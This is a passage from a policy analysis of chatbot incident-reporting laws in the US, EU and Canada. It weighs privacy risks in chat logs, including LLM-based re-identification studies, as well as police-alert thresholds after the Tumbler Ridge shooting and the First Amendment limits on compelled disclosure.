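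The companies' objections explain some of these changes. In April, CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to the committee's analysis, the coalition considered the compliance duties too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, a technology trade group, was concerned that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

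The complaint about startups is fair when applied to audits, because an auditor's fee takes a much larger share of a small company's revenue. It is a weaker reason to drop the attorney general's yearly report or researchers' access, which would have cost operators little once the audits existed. OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools".

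In 2025 the California legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California’s AI Companion Bills* describes intense lobbying over that bill and SB 243. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill.

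### Does ChatGPT count as a companion?

A reporting duty does little good if it excludes the chatbots most people use. State laws define the chatbots they cover in different ways, and it isn't always clear whether general-purpose chatbots are included.

California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do. It must give human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes customer service bots, internal business tools, video game characters and stand-alone voice devices. ChatGPT has a memory and a friendly manner, so it could well meet this definition. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis suggests it doesn't, because it contrasts companion bots such as Replika with "general-purpose models like ChatGPT or Gemini". But lawmakers used the same definition in SB 1119, which they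 named after a ChatGPT user, so by 2026 they evidently expected the definition to include ChatGPT.

Oregon's definition covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship or companionship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT as an assistant and that ChatGPT rarely asks such questions unprompted. Oregon's exclusion for productivity and education software probably wouldn't cover ChatGPT, since it applies only to software that operates "solely" for such purposes.

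Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language, which covers any bot that simulates human conversation and interaction. On its face, this includes every general-purpose chatbot, so which chatbots are covered depends more on the exemptions than on the definition.

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled Oregon's, but every one except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could include those built into a search engine or a messaging app. Transformer named Google and Meta as companies that might benefit. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the most restrictive let only the attorney general enforce the rules. A campaigner told Transformer that some attorneys general lack the staff to do so.

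Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about its part in shaping the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he hadn't seen any model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers. The similar wording and Google's public support make some coordination likely, but they don't prove that Google wrote the bills.

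That September, NPR reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to the drafting of many state bills, and that some of those already enacted would exempt most of the most popular chatbots. NPR also found at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots. If an exemption covered Gemini, the referral that Google says it gave Jonathan Gavalas would not be counted.

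By April 20, Colorado's bill no longer had a general exemption for chatbots inside other services. It still excluded voice assistants and tools for a single narrow topic, but only if they couldn't produce sexually explicit material or keep up a conversation about suicide or self-harm. This test is sensible because it depends on what could happen to a user, not on where the company has placed the chatbot. Oregon's version excludes a stand-alone voice assistant regardless of what it can discuss.

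Companies want narrow laws for reasons besides avoiding liability. Chatbot laws usually combine reporting with design rules, such as requiring reminders that the user is talking to a machine, and some of these rules make little sense for a tool that tracks parcels. The Chamber of Progress also objects to rules that depend on the user's age. Bagchi argued that a company can't verify that someone is a minor "without being privacy invasive", so a strict rule could lead companies to collect more data about everyone.

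That argument applies to the rules for minors but hardly at all to a yearly total, which a company can report without knowing anyone's age. A legislature could exempt a general-purpose chatbot from some of the design rules and still require its operator to report. But the laws mostly use one definition for all their requirements, so a company that is exempt from the design rules is usually exempt from reporting too.

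### Federal proposals and model bills

Congress hasn't passed a law of this kind. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) listed three federal chatbot proposals, compared with 98 bills in 34 states. The White House said in June that it would not burden AI companies with heavy regulation.

A federal agency can demand information without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection rules, ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. In such an inquiry, the agency can ask for more than any of the state reports contain. But the inquiry covers only the companies and questions the agency chooses, and it can't show whether a problem is growing unless the agency repeats it.

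In January 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and other consumer groups published the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law for state legislators to adapt. It would classify chatbots as products, set standards for liability and let a state attorney general write safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Legislators in Arizona and Vermont have introduced bills based on the model law.

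In those states, classifying chatbots as products would settle the question that makes the EU's product safety regulation so uncertain. The power to write safety rules could matter more for reporting, since an attorney general might use it to make companies report detection rates, false alarm rates and the number of users. But such a rule would depend on who held the office, whereas a legislature could write the metrics into the law.

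Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models report serious incidents in detail but in confidence, whereas California's referral totals will be public.

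## What can be reported without exposing the person?

California's referral totals will contain no information about any single user, but a case report describes one person's illness or death. When the case involves a chatbot, the best evidence is often a transcript in which that person wrote things they had told nobody else.

### What a chat log gives away

People interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) often told chatbots things they wouldn't tell another person, because the chats felt private and free of judgement. A long log can therefore cover a user's health, sex life, debts, family quarrels and legal troubles. It also names friends, partners and therapists, who never agreed to appear in it.

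Users also give away facts that identify them. Public collections of chats contain email addresses, passport numbers and locations as well as health conditions, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025). In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used a language model to assess 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. After software had replaced names, places and phone numbers with generic markers, the model still found personal health information in 21.31% of the conversations and rated 3.62% as a high or extreme privacy risk.

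Zaman and Hoque also looked at what ChatGPT had saved in its memory about these users. It had saved more than 95% of the entries without the user asking, and some recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. An operator that attached such a memory file to an incident report could report that a user had an illness no doctor had diagnosed.

Someone who tries to be discreet still reveals a good deal. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 conversations between a chatbot and simulated users instructed to treat personal information as private. Each simulated user had a profile of 21 facts, such as age, occupation and use of medication, taken from a US health survey. A second model then inferred what it could of the profile from the conversation alone. It could infer 33–41% of each profile,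 and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the facts it inferred. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, which is unsurprising given their subject. But longer conversations weren't noticeably more revealing than the rest, and neither were those with the most distressed users, so a short excerpt isn't automatically safe.

### Taking the name out

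Removing the name often isn't enough, because other details combined can identify a person. By a well-known older estimate, ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of people in the United States. Deaths are particularly easy to trace. If a public report on the invented 41-year-old man gave his age, county and month of death, anyone could look for a matching obituary.

Tracing someone from free text used to take a skilled person hours. Language models that can search the web now do it cheaply. Several research teams have shown this using 1,250 interviews about AI use at work, which the AI company Anthropic published after removing some identifying details. The interviewees had consented, but Li argues in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) that the consent wording stressed the benefits and played down the risk of re-identification. Li traced 6 of 24 scientists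 by matching the projects they described to published papers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues named 11 of 33 scientists and judged nine of the names correct. Their method cost $1 to $4 per person.

Across all 1,250 interviews, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified 43 matches between interviews and people, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counted 53, including some that only narrowed the search to a small group, such as one paper's coauthors. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees' identities, so the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. Scientists who discuss their own projects are unusually easy to identify.

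To get a test with known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best model configurations identified the person behind 47–48% of the interviews. Wen and Li then compared ways of disguising the text on 143 interviews that at least one model had traced. The last column of the table is about incident reports, which the experiment did not cover.

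| Change to the text | Average share still identified | Likely cost to an incident report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | None |
| Software masks names and similar identifiers | 62.0% | Small |
| The same, followed by a paraphrase | 45.9% | Loses the exact words of the user and the chatbot |
| A trained model finds the most identifying passages and removes them | 35.1% | May remove the event that set off the crisis |
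| False details replace true ones | 34.2% | Makes the facts unreliable |

In Wen and Li's test, at least one model could identify the person in 85.3% of 143 interviews with only names masked. That figure overstates the risk for most people, because the researchers chose interviews they knew to be traceable and everyone in them had a public profile. But chat logs contain far more clues. Each interviewee contributed roughly 800 words, while the logs of 19 people in a study of delusional conversations averaged more than 20,000 messages.

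Wrong guesses do harm too. When a model in Wen and Li's test found the right person in its search results but settled on someone else, it usually named a specific individual. If that happened with a published account of psychosis, a stranger could become known for an illness they never had.

Masking the names in a transcript does not make it safe to publish. An investigator can still read the transcript in confidence, and would probably learn more from it than the public would from a version altered enough to make the person hard to identify.

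### Who may send a report

The law depends more on who holds the information than on how sensitive it is.

The main US health privacy rule, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. It allows a psychiatrist to tell a public health authority about a patient's mania without the patient's consent, if the law authorises that authority to collect such information to prevent or control disease, injury or disability. The FDA is a public health authority, but a state attorney general normally isn't, so a psychiatrist who wanted to use the complaint channel that Adam's Law creates in California would probably have to get the patient's permission or remove identifying details first. A therapist who keeps notes apart from the medical record usually needs the patient's written authorisation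 to disclose them, even for a public health report.

HIPAA doesn't restrict information that no longer identifies the patient. The simplest way to meet its standard is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, and every date more specific than a year. Losing the month makes chatbot reports less useful, because an investigator who knows only that a delusion began in 2025 can't tell whether it came before or after the faulty GPT-4o update that April. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small, which can allow the report to keep the month.

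HIPAA seldom applies to chatbot companies, because people use their products directly rather than through a clinic. *Engagement-Optimized Care* notes that courts can subpoena the conversations and that companies' terms allow them to share data. The company with the fullest record of a person's crisis therefore owes them less confidentiality than their therapist does.

Some states have begun to change this with consumer health data laws. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers information that reveals a person's mental health, including anything a company infers from other data. A company generally needs consent to share such information unless sharing it is necessary to provide the service the person requested. The act exempts information used only for the public health purposes that HIPAA describes, so an operator could probably report a case to a health agency. The operator would have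 a much weaker case for sending the same file to a nonprofit incident database.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category that companies and public bodies may not use unless an exception applies. One exception is the person's explicit consent. Another covers public health, including the safety of medicines and medical devices, but it requires an EU or national law with specific safeguards, so a voluntary code isn't enough. Drug companies have such a law. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot would have to rely on the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, which doesn't specify how much health data a report may contain.

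The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, but whether information is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, given the cost and the technology available. When a search costs a few dollars, a text that counted as anonymous five years ago may not count as anonymous now.

A reporting law could settle much of this question by specifying who receives reports and what data an operator may send. Until then, a cautious company can cite privacy as a reason to send nothing, even though drug companies routinely report suicidal patients under a code instead of a name.

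### Children and the dead

Parents usually exercise a child's privacy rights under HIPAA. In the EU, an online service that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's permission if the child is below a certain age, which each country sets between 13 and 16. These rules are based on the assumption that the parent is protecting the child, but a teenager may have told a chatbot about abuse at home, or about being gay in a family that would not accept it. A parent who reads the whole transcript to approve a report will learn these things. A regulator can study the chatbot's replies without its staff or the parents linking every message to a named child.

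Children also report for themselves. In the Human Line Project data, 12 of the 95 first-hand accounts concerned someone under 18. Some of those children would probably not have reported if the form had required a parent's signature.

Privacy protection after death varies by jurisdiction. HIPAA covers a patient's records for 50 years after death. The GDPR doesn't apply to the dead, but member states can make their own rules, and Denmark extends protection for ten years. Under either law, the chats may still contain sensitive facts about living people, so a mother who publishes her son's last conversations may also reveal what he wrote about his sister.

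### From a support group to a university

The Human Line Project's accounts show how reports can reach researchers without the names. Morrin and colleagues describe the path.

1. A user or relative filled in a form on the group's website. The form for relatives asked for a name, the affected person's age and country, the chatbot, the type of harm and when it happened. It also had space to describe how the person had changed.
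2. The Human Line Project removed identifying details.
3. The group sent the accounts to King's College London under a data-sharing agreement, which allowed the college to use them only for this non-commercial study. The college's ethics committee approved the work, and the researchers received no contact details.
4. Raters with clinical experience converted the accounts into categories, such as "delusions present", and the researchers published the totals.
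5. Other researchers may request the coded data. They need the approval of the data controller, the body legally responsible for the data, and must sign an agreement on how they will use it. The original free text is not public.

The paper is inconsistent about the second step. Its abstract says the group removed direct identifiers, such as names, but its methods section says the group removed "all direct and indirect identifiers". The latter can't be literally true, because the results include people's ages, genders, continents, marital status and employment, which are all indirect identifiers. The group probably removed the more specific ones, such as employers and towns. The paper also publishes counts as small as one, such as a single case from Africa, whereas the Danish hospital researchers withheld every count below five. That count reveals little on its own, but it could help identify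 the person if someone combined it with other tables.

This process also limited what the researchers could learn. Nobody could check a diagnosis against a medical record, and the researchers couldn't go back to a relative to ask whether the insomnia came before or after the chatbot use. Recovery appears in 8 of the 185 accounts and continuing symptoms in 30, so for most people the outcome is unclear. Without an account name, the researchers couldn't ask the operator for the conversation or the model version.

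A reporting scheme could avoid some of these losses by giving each case a code and letting one trusted body keep the key that links codes to people. Researchers could then send questions about a case through that body without learning the person's identity. Under the GDPR the coded accounts would still be personal data, because someone could link them back to the person, so the scheme would need a legal basis and good security. Meeting those requirements seems worthwhile if it lets researchers verify a hospital admission.

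### Reporting someone who hasn't agreed

Of the 90 people who wrote to the Human Line Project about someone else, 40 were parents, children or siblings, 27 were partners and eight were friends. The affected people may not have known that anyone had written about them, and some would surely have objected.

A scheme that always required consent would lose many of the worst cases, although consent is usually the best basis for sharing a medical story. Loss of insight was common in the relatives' accounts, and a man who believes he has discovered a law of physics won't agree to a report that calls this a delusion. People who have died can't consent either. Drug regulators already accept reports from relatives, such as the husband of the woman who took the invented migraine medicine.

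But relatives can be wrong, and a few may have reasons to exaggerate. Three of the writers were ex-partners, and the form listed divorce and the loss of child custody among the possible harms. Even an unverified report that a named mother was delusional could hurt her in a custody case. This is a strong argument for leaving the name out of the regulator's file and barring the file's use in legal proceedings against the person.

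Illness doesn't automatically remove a person's ability to consent. Someone with psychosis may understand what it means to send an account to a regulator, but someone in a manic state may agree too readily, hand over a year of conversations and regret it a month later. A scheme could accept a short account from either the user or a relative, then ask the user again about the full transcript once they were better. It could also let the user correct the account or withdraw the transcript.

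Transcripts need stricter treatment than a relative's own observations. A wife who reports that her husband stopped sleeping and lost his job is describing her own life. If she copies his conversations from an unlocked phone, she discloses what he wrote in private, along with whatever he said about other people.

### Tumbler Ridge and alerts to police

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after it was flagged for worrying activity, but did not tell the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

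*The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (Nunnelley, 2026) quotes the company's threshold for telling police as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A test of imminence can easily miss an attack eight months away. A looser test would send police to many more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Even in the 19 chat logs from people in serious trouble, more than a third of the messages a model flagged as violent were false alarms.

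The nearest comparison is a therapist's duty to warn. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens with violence. California has since narrowed the duty to threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states permit a warning but don't require one.

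A therapist making this decision knows the patient and can ask what he meant, see him again the next day or arrange a hospital admission. An operator may have only a flagged passage from a stranger, and the passage could be fiction. Nunnelley, a law professor, says that health professionals decide whether to report within a wider set of duties, including confidentiality, informed consent and acting in the patient's interest. None of these duties applies to a chatbot. She regards a duty to report as one option among several and thinks governments should regulate the whole relationship between chatbots and the people who confide in them.

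Canada's main response is *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which the government introduced in June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services and chatbots. The commission would have to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously harm another person. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's because the danger need not be imminent, but the guidelines wouldn't oblige a company to call the police. The guidelines also leave out people who are a danger only to themselves. For them, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment.

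Operators would also have to publish a digital safety plan. It must give the number of times they notified police and the number of user complaints about each type of harmful behaviour, including encouraging an emotional attachment that leads someone to withdraw from others or "disconnect from reality". The plan may not contain personal information, and the public version must omit the circumstances of each police notification. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the bill makes companies publish policies and statistics instead of reporting each incident. The law firm also sees unresolved privacy questions in how the commission would share information with the RCMP.

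The bill's duties exclude private messages on social media but not conversations with chatbots. Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* describes the exclusion as a way to preserve privacy. Covering chatbot conversations makes sense for rules about what the chatbot writes, since the company is responsible for that, but less sense for what the user writes, which may be more intimate than anything in their messages to friends. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. A legal duty to pass conversations to the police would probably raise that issue more strongly than a guideline does.

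The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. British Columbia's attorney general has asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that existing criminal law applies to these companies, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

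Almost all of this debate is about alerts, but OpenAI could have filed a product report about the same account. In June 2025 it could have told a regulator which model the person used, how the model responded to talk of violence and whether its safeguards worked, without naming the person. The report would not have stopped the shooting, but it might have exposed a fault that affected other users. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has been seeking similar information since February 2026, including the chatbot's specific interactions with the shooter. OpenAI didn't provide it, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order.

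Using one channel for both purposes would discourage product reports. A sister who wants a regulator to know that a chatbot encouraged her brother's delusions may stay silent if her report could bring armed police to his door. Staff who read product reports will occasionally find a credible threat to someone's life, so they need a narrow rule for passing it on. People should be able to read that rule before they file a report.

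### Does monitoring make people say less?

If users expect a company to report them, they may stop telling chatbots that they are suicidal. The chatbot then couldn't refer them to help, and the operator's incident figures might improve even though its users were no better off. This worry is plausible, since people confide in chatbots partly because the conversations feel private.

The available evidence weakly suggests the opposite. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, people who knew more about how companies use chat data weren't reliably more worried or more careful. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* describes a similar conflict between the privacy people say they want and what they type. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who had agreed to have their chats recorded in return for free access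 to a chatbot.

But agreeing to a notice about data collection, which many people hardly read, is very different from believing that the police might come. WildChat's users also didn't have to create an account, so they may have felt anonymous. None of these studies compared what the same people disclosed before and after learning that someone might report them. People who said nothing out of fear would also not appear in a collection of chats.

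An operator could test this by showing randomly chosen groups of users different notices, one saying that staff may contact the police about threats to others and another saying that regulators receive only reports about the product that don't name users. It could then compare how often each group mentioned suicide and followed a referral to a crisis service. If only the notice about police lowered these rates, the case for keeping product reports separate would be much stronger.

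## Should companies be obliged to report individual cases?

An operator in the US that learns of a user's death or psychosis generally doesn't have to tell any public authority, because most chatbot laws require only yearly totals or no reports. A case report about the product that leaves out the user's name would avoid many of the privacy problems.

### The case for a duty

Psychological harm from a chatbot usually develops where nobody else can see it. In the 2026 Brookings webinar *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue*, the health law scholar Sara Gerke said that people use chatbots in "silos", so others don't know how the conversations affect them. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, added that parents tend to discover a child's social media account because someone else sees it, but that with chatbots even some parents who were watching closely could not find out.

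The operator usually has the only full record. A relative or friend may find part of it on a laptop, as Sophie Rottenberg's friend did, but can't tell whether other users had similar conversations with the same model version that week, which the operator can check.

Single cases can also reveal faults that don't show up in totals. A count of crisis referrals would not include the man who developed paranoia after chatbot misinformation led him to replace table salt with a toxic chemical. With a detailed report of his case, a regulator could ask the company about the specific answer the chatbot gave him, and the company could test whether its current model still gives it.

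Companies could disclose such cases voluntarily, but they have little reason to continue once disclosure hurts them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) warns that companies can quietly drop voluntary commitments, and says that AI companies have kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Bernstein's policy brief *From Bans to Recalls* (2026) argues that a company that makes a safer, less engaging companion loses users to its competitors. A company would also lose users by being the only one to publish its worst cases, because it would look worse than competitors that publish nothing.

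Lawsuits are an unreliable substitute for mandatory reporting. Gerke expects them to be hard to win because companies' disclaimers state that the chatbot doesn't give medical or psychological advice. A company can also go bankrupt before a trial, which normally puts lawsuits against it on hold. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation expects its technology to remain in use under licence. A reporting duty could pass to whoever operates the product next.

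### Who supports a duty

Few people in the debate over chatbots have asked specifically for companies to be obliged to report individual cases. The research institute Data & Society comes closest. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, Oduro (2026) asks states to require standardised reports to attorneys general on "high-risk events", such as escalating self-harm or the reinforcement of delusions. She also wants aggregate figures, including false alarms, missed cases and the time it takes to hand a user over to a human.

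Some clinicians want a reporting system like the one for medicines. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student, Ramos, calls for continuous surveillance and public reporting of adverse effects. It accuses companies of failing to report harm openly. Its evidence covers about 30 chatbots but mixes real cases with stress tests, in which researchers posed as vulnerable users, so it shows what can go wrong better than how often it does. Frances and Ramos do not speak for a professional body.

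Among families, Matthew Raine has been the most direct. His complaint to the Senate subcommittee included OpenAI's failure to report flagged users to regulators.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center's model bill would leave any reporting duty to attorneys general. A podcast with staff from New America's Open Technology Institute and the nonprofit LGBT Tech, *How should we approach chatbots mental health and privacy concerns* (Stewart, Saubestre and Gardner, 2026), stressed that measures against mental health risks must also protect users' privacy. A coded case report could meet that requirement, but sending whole transcripts to a state agency probably wouldn't.

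In California, OpenAI supported Adam's Law, which does not require companies to report individual cases, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version. But by signing the EU's Code of Practice, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies agreed to make confidential reports on individual deaths. That makes it hard for them to argue that case reports are unworkable in principle.

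Many critics of the companies have priorities other than mandatory reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants published safety tests and a legal duty of care towards minors. All three panellists in the Brookings webinar chose age limits when asked which single safeguard they would impose the next morning. An age limit would not have protected the hypothetical 41-year-old man who died after five months of conversations, or most of the people in the Human Line Project's accounts.

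### Too many reports, or too few

A duty to report individual cases could be limited to serious outcomes that the company knows about. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, and no regulator could read a case report on each of them. Companies can also object that they seldom learn what happened to a user after a chat, but that is why the limited duty would produce far fewer reports.

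The number of reports would probably be manageable. Roughly 107,000 suicides a year would be expected among OpenAI's users even if chatbots had no effect. If OpenAI reported all of them, the total would be equal to only 6% of the reports that the EU's drug database received in 2025. Hospital admissions and suicide attempts would add to the total, but the company would hear of only a small share of cases, and it would have to report only those where someone had a reason to suspect the chatbot had contributed.

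Oduro's proposal would need a limit of this kind. Detection software finds "self-harm escalation" in conversations, so reporting each instance separately would again produce too many reports. Counts are better for those events. However, a threshold based on outcomes excludes near misses, such as the user whose sister talked him out of stopping his medication.

With such a threshold, the duty would depend on people outside the company telling it what happened. Families are the obvious source, and Adam's Law will give them a channel for incidents involving children. In *Counter AI chatbot abuse by mandating user feedback channels, transparency* (Koh, 2026), a Straits Times article, academics in Singapore urge the government to require operators to let users flag harmful replies. Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University compares this to reporting harmful posts on social media. Oduro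 would add human review of high-risk complaints and deadlines for the company's response. But a button inside the app is of little use to a widow who can't unlock her husband's phone, so relatives also need a way to report without an account.

Clinicians could report hospital admissions if they asked patients about chatbots, but the Danish notes suggest they seldom did. Coroners are better placed to investigate a death because they can often obtain the person's phone. In England and Wales, a coroner who believes that a person or organisation should act to prevent future deaths must already write to them, and they have 56 days to reply. A chatbot operator that received such a letter would find it hard to deny knowing about the death.

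Schools and other organisations that offer chatbots may notice changes in their users that the chatbot's maker can't. Bernstein asks whether a school should have to report on AI tutors that act as companions to students. A teacher may well see that a student has stopped talking to classmates, but a legal duty on every school would be excessive until someone has tested what teachers can reliably recognise.

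### Penalising the company that looks

Suppose two operators each have 100 users a year who are admitted to hospital with psychosis in circumstances that give reasonable grounds to suspect the chatbot. Operator A reads every complaint and asks follow-up questions, so it learns of 40 cases and reports them. Operator B hardly reads its complaints and reports 4. A newspaper could easily conclude that A's chatbot is ten times as dangerous as B's.

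A badly designed duty to report could discourage companies from looking for cases, which is a serious objection. But a regulator can tell companies that look from those that don't if relatives and clinicians also report cases to it directly. Suppose it learns of 25 cases from each of two companies this way, and finds that company A had already reported 10 of its 25 while company B had reported only one.

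| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the company reported | 40 | 4 |
| Cases others reported | 25 | 25 |
| Cases on both lists | 10 | 1 |
| Estimated total | 40 × 25 / 10 = 100 | 4 × 25 / 1 = 100 |

A found 10 of the 25 outside cases, or 40%. If its 40 reports are also about 40% of all its cases, the total is about 100. B found 4%, so the estimate from its 4 reports is also about 100. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

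The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. But people who write to the regulator have often written to the company too, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The estimate for B is also very rough, since a second match would halve it to 50. Even so, 10 matches for A against one for B would be good evidence that B wasn't looking for cases, and the regulator could penalise B for that rather than A for its 40 reports.

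The duty could also make it harder for companies to avoid knowing about incidents. The EU Code already requires signatories to look for incidents in outside sources. A US law could treat a company as knowing about every complaint it has received, even if no one has read it.

### Reports in court

A company that reports a death may worry that the report will be used against it in a lawsuit. Medical device makers have the same worry, which section 803.16 of the FDA's device regulations partly addresses. Under that section, as under the US drug rule and the EU Code, a report is not automatically an admission of fault.

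Even with these provisions, a lawyer for the next family could use a report to argue that the company already knew of the danger. Congress gave hospitals stronger protection. In private lawsuits, nobody can use a hospital's own report about a device as evidence unless the hospital knew the report was false. This protection is easier to justify for a hospital, which didn't make the device, than for an operator reporting on its own chatbot.

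A reasonable compromise would keep the incident report out of private lawsuits but leave the chat logs, internal emails and safety tests available. Families could still obtain everything they could have obtained without the reporting law. Reporting also adds less risk for companies than it may seem, at least once a family has sued. The Raines' lawyers built their case on conversations and company records, without any incident report.

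A duty to report would put companies at more legal risk when the family doesn't know about the chatbot, because a report could lead relatives to find out and bring a lawsuit they otherwise wouldn't have. A company might resist the duty for this reason, but it is a poor reason for a legislature to reject it.

### Free speech

In the US, a law that makes a company disclose information has to satisfy the First Amendment. Courts apply a fairly lenient test to commercial speech, such as facts about a product's price. They apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to most other compelled speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is no broader than necessary.

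Opponents of reporting laws rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). A California law required large social media companies to tell the attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that a company takes a position on a political dispute when it defines hate speech, so the reports weren't commercial speech. California didn't argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny. The court ordered a preliminary injunction covering both the definitions and the counts, but it didn't decide whether the state could require companies to describe their enforcement methods in general.

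A year later, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), the same court upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report and explain large price increases. Judge Koh, writing for the majority, listed adverse event reports on medical devices among the many reporting duties common in modern government. She read *X Corp.* as a case about forcing companies to express political opinions. Judge Bea dissented in part, because he thought Oregon could not make companies explain their pricing strategy. But even he accepted that it could require plain facts, such as a drug's price and total sales.

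The majority also discussed *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 ruling that bears more directly on psychological harm. The court in that case applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online businesses assess how their data practices might harm children, because the law forced them to give opinions on a controversial subject. A company might cite that ruling to challenge the risk assessments in Adam's Law. A case-reporting rule is easier to defend if it requires the date, the model version, the known outcome and the relevant messages. Asking whether the chatbot "reinforced a delusion" would require the company to make a judgement, though a clinical rather than a political one. The regulator's clinicians could make that judgement instead.

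These rulings don't settle the general test. Koh thought reporting duties shouldn't automatically face strict scrutiny unless the reports count as commercial speech, but she didn't need to decide this because Oregon's law survived either way. The drug companies appealed, and on June 22, 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) takes this as a sign that the justices may hear the case. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes Oregon's law. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) cites legal experts who think a ruling could affect other industries.

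In *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Burnham, Mehes and colleagues, 2026), xAI argues that compelled disclosure, even of facts alone, usually calls for strict scrutiny. Its main concern is keeping its training data secret. xAI concedes in a footnote that health and safety warnings may get a more lenient test because of their long history. A confidential report to a regulator isn't a warning to consumers, but regulators need such reports to know what to warn about. The Supreme Court could limit Oregon's demand for explanations without affecting safety reports. If it accepted xAI's broader argument, companies could also challenge drug and device reporting, which may make the justices cautious.

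### Small companies and helpful services

Bernstein answers the complaint about bureaucratic burden by pointing out that companies already collect data on how people use their products, and can use AI to monitor them. This answers only part of the complaint. Usage data can show that someone talked to a chatbot for seven hours a night, but not that they later went into hospital. Recording complaints, contacting families and writing reports also takes trained staff, whom a startup may not have.

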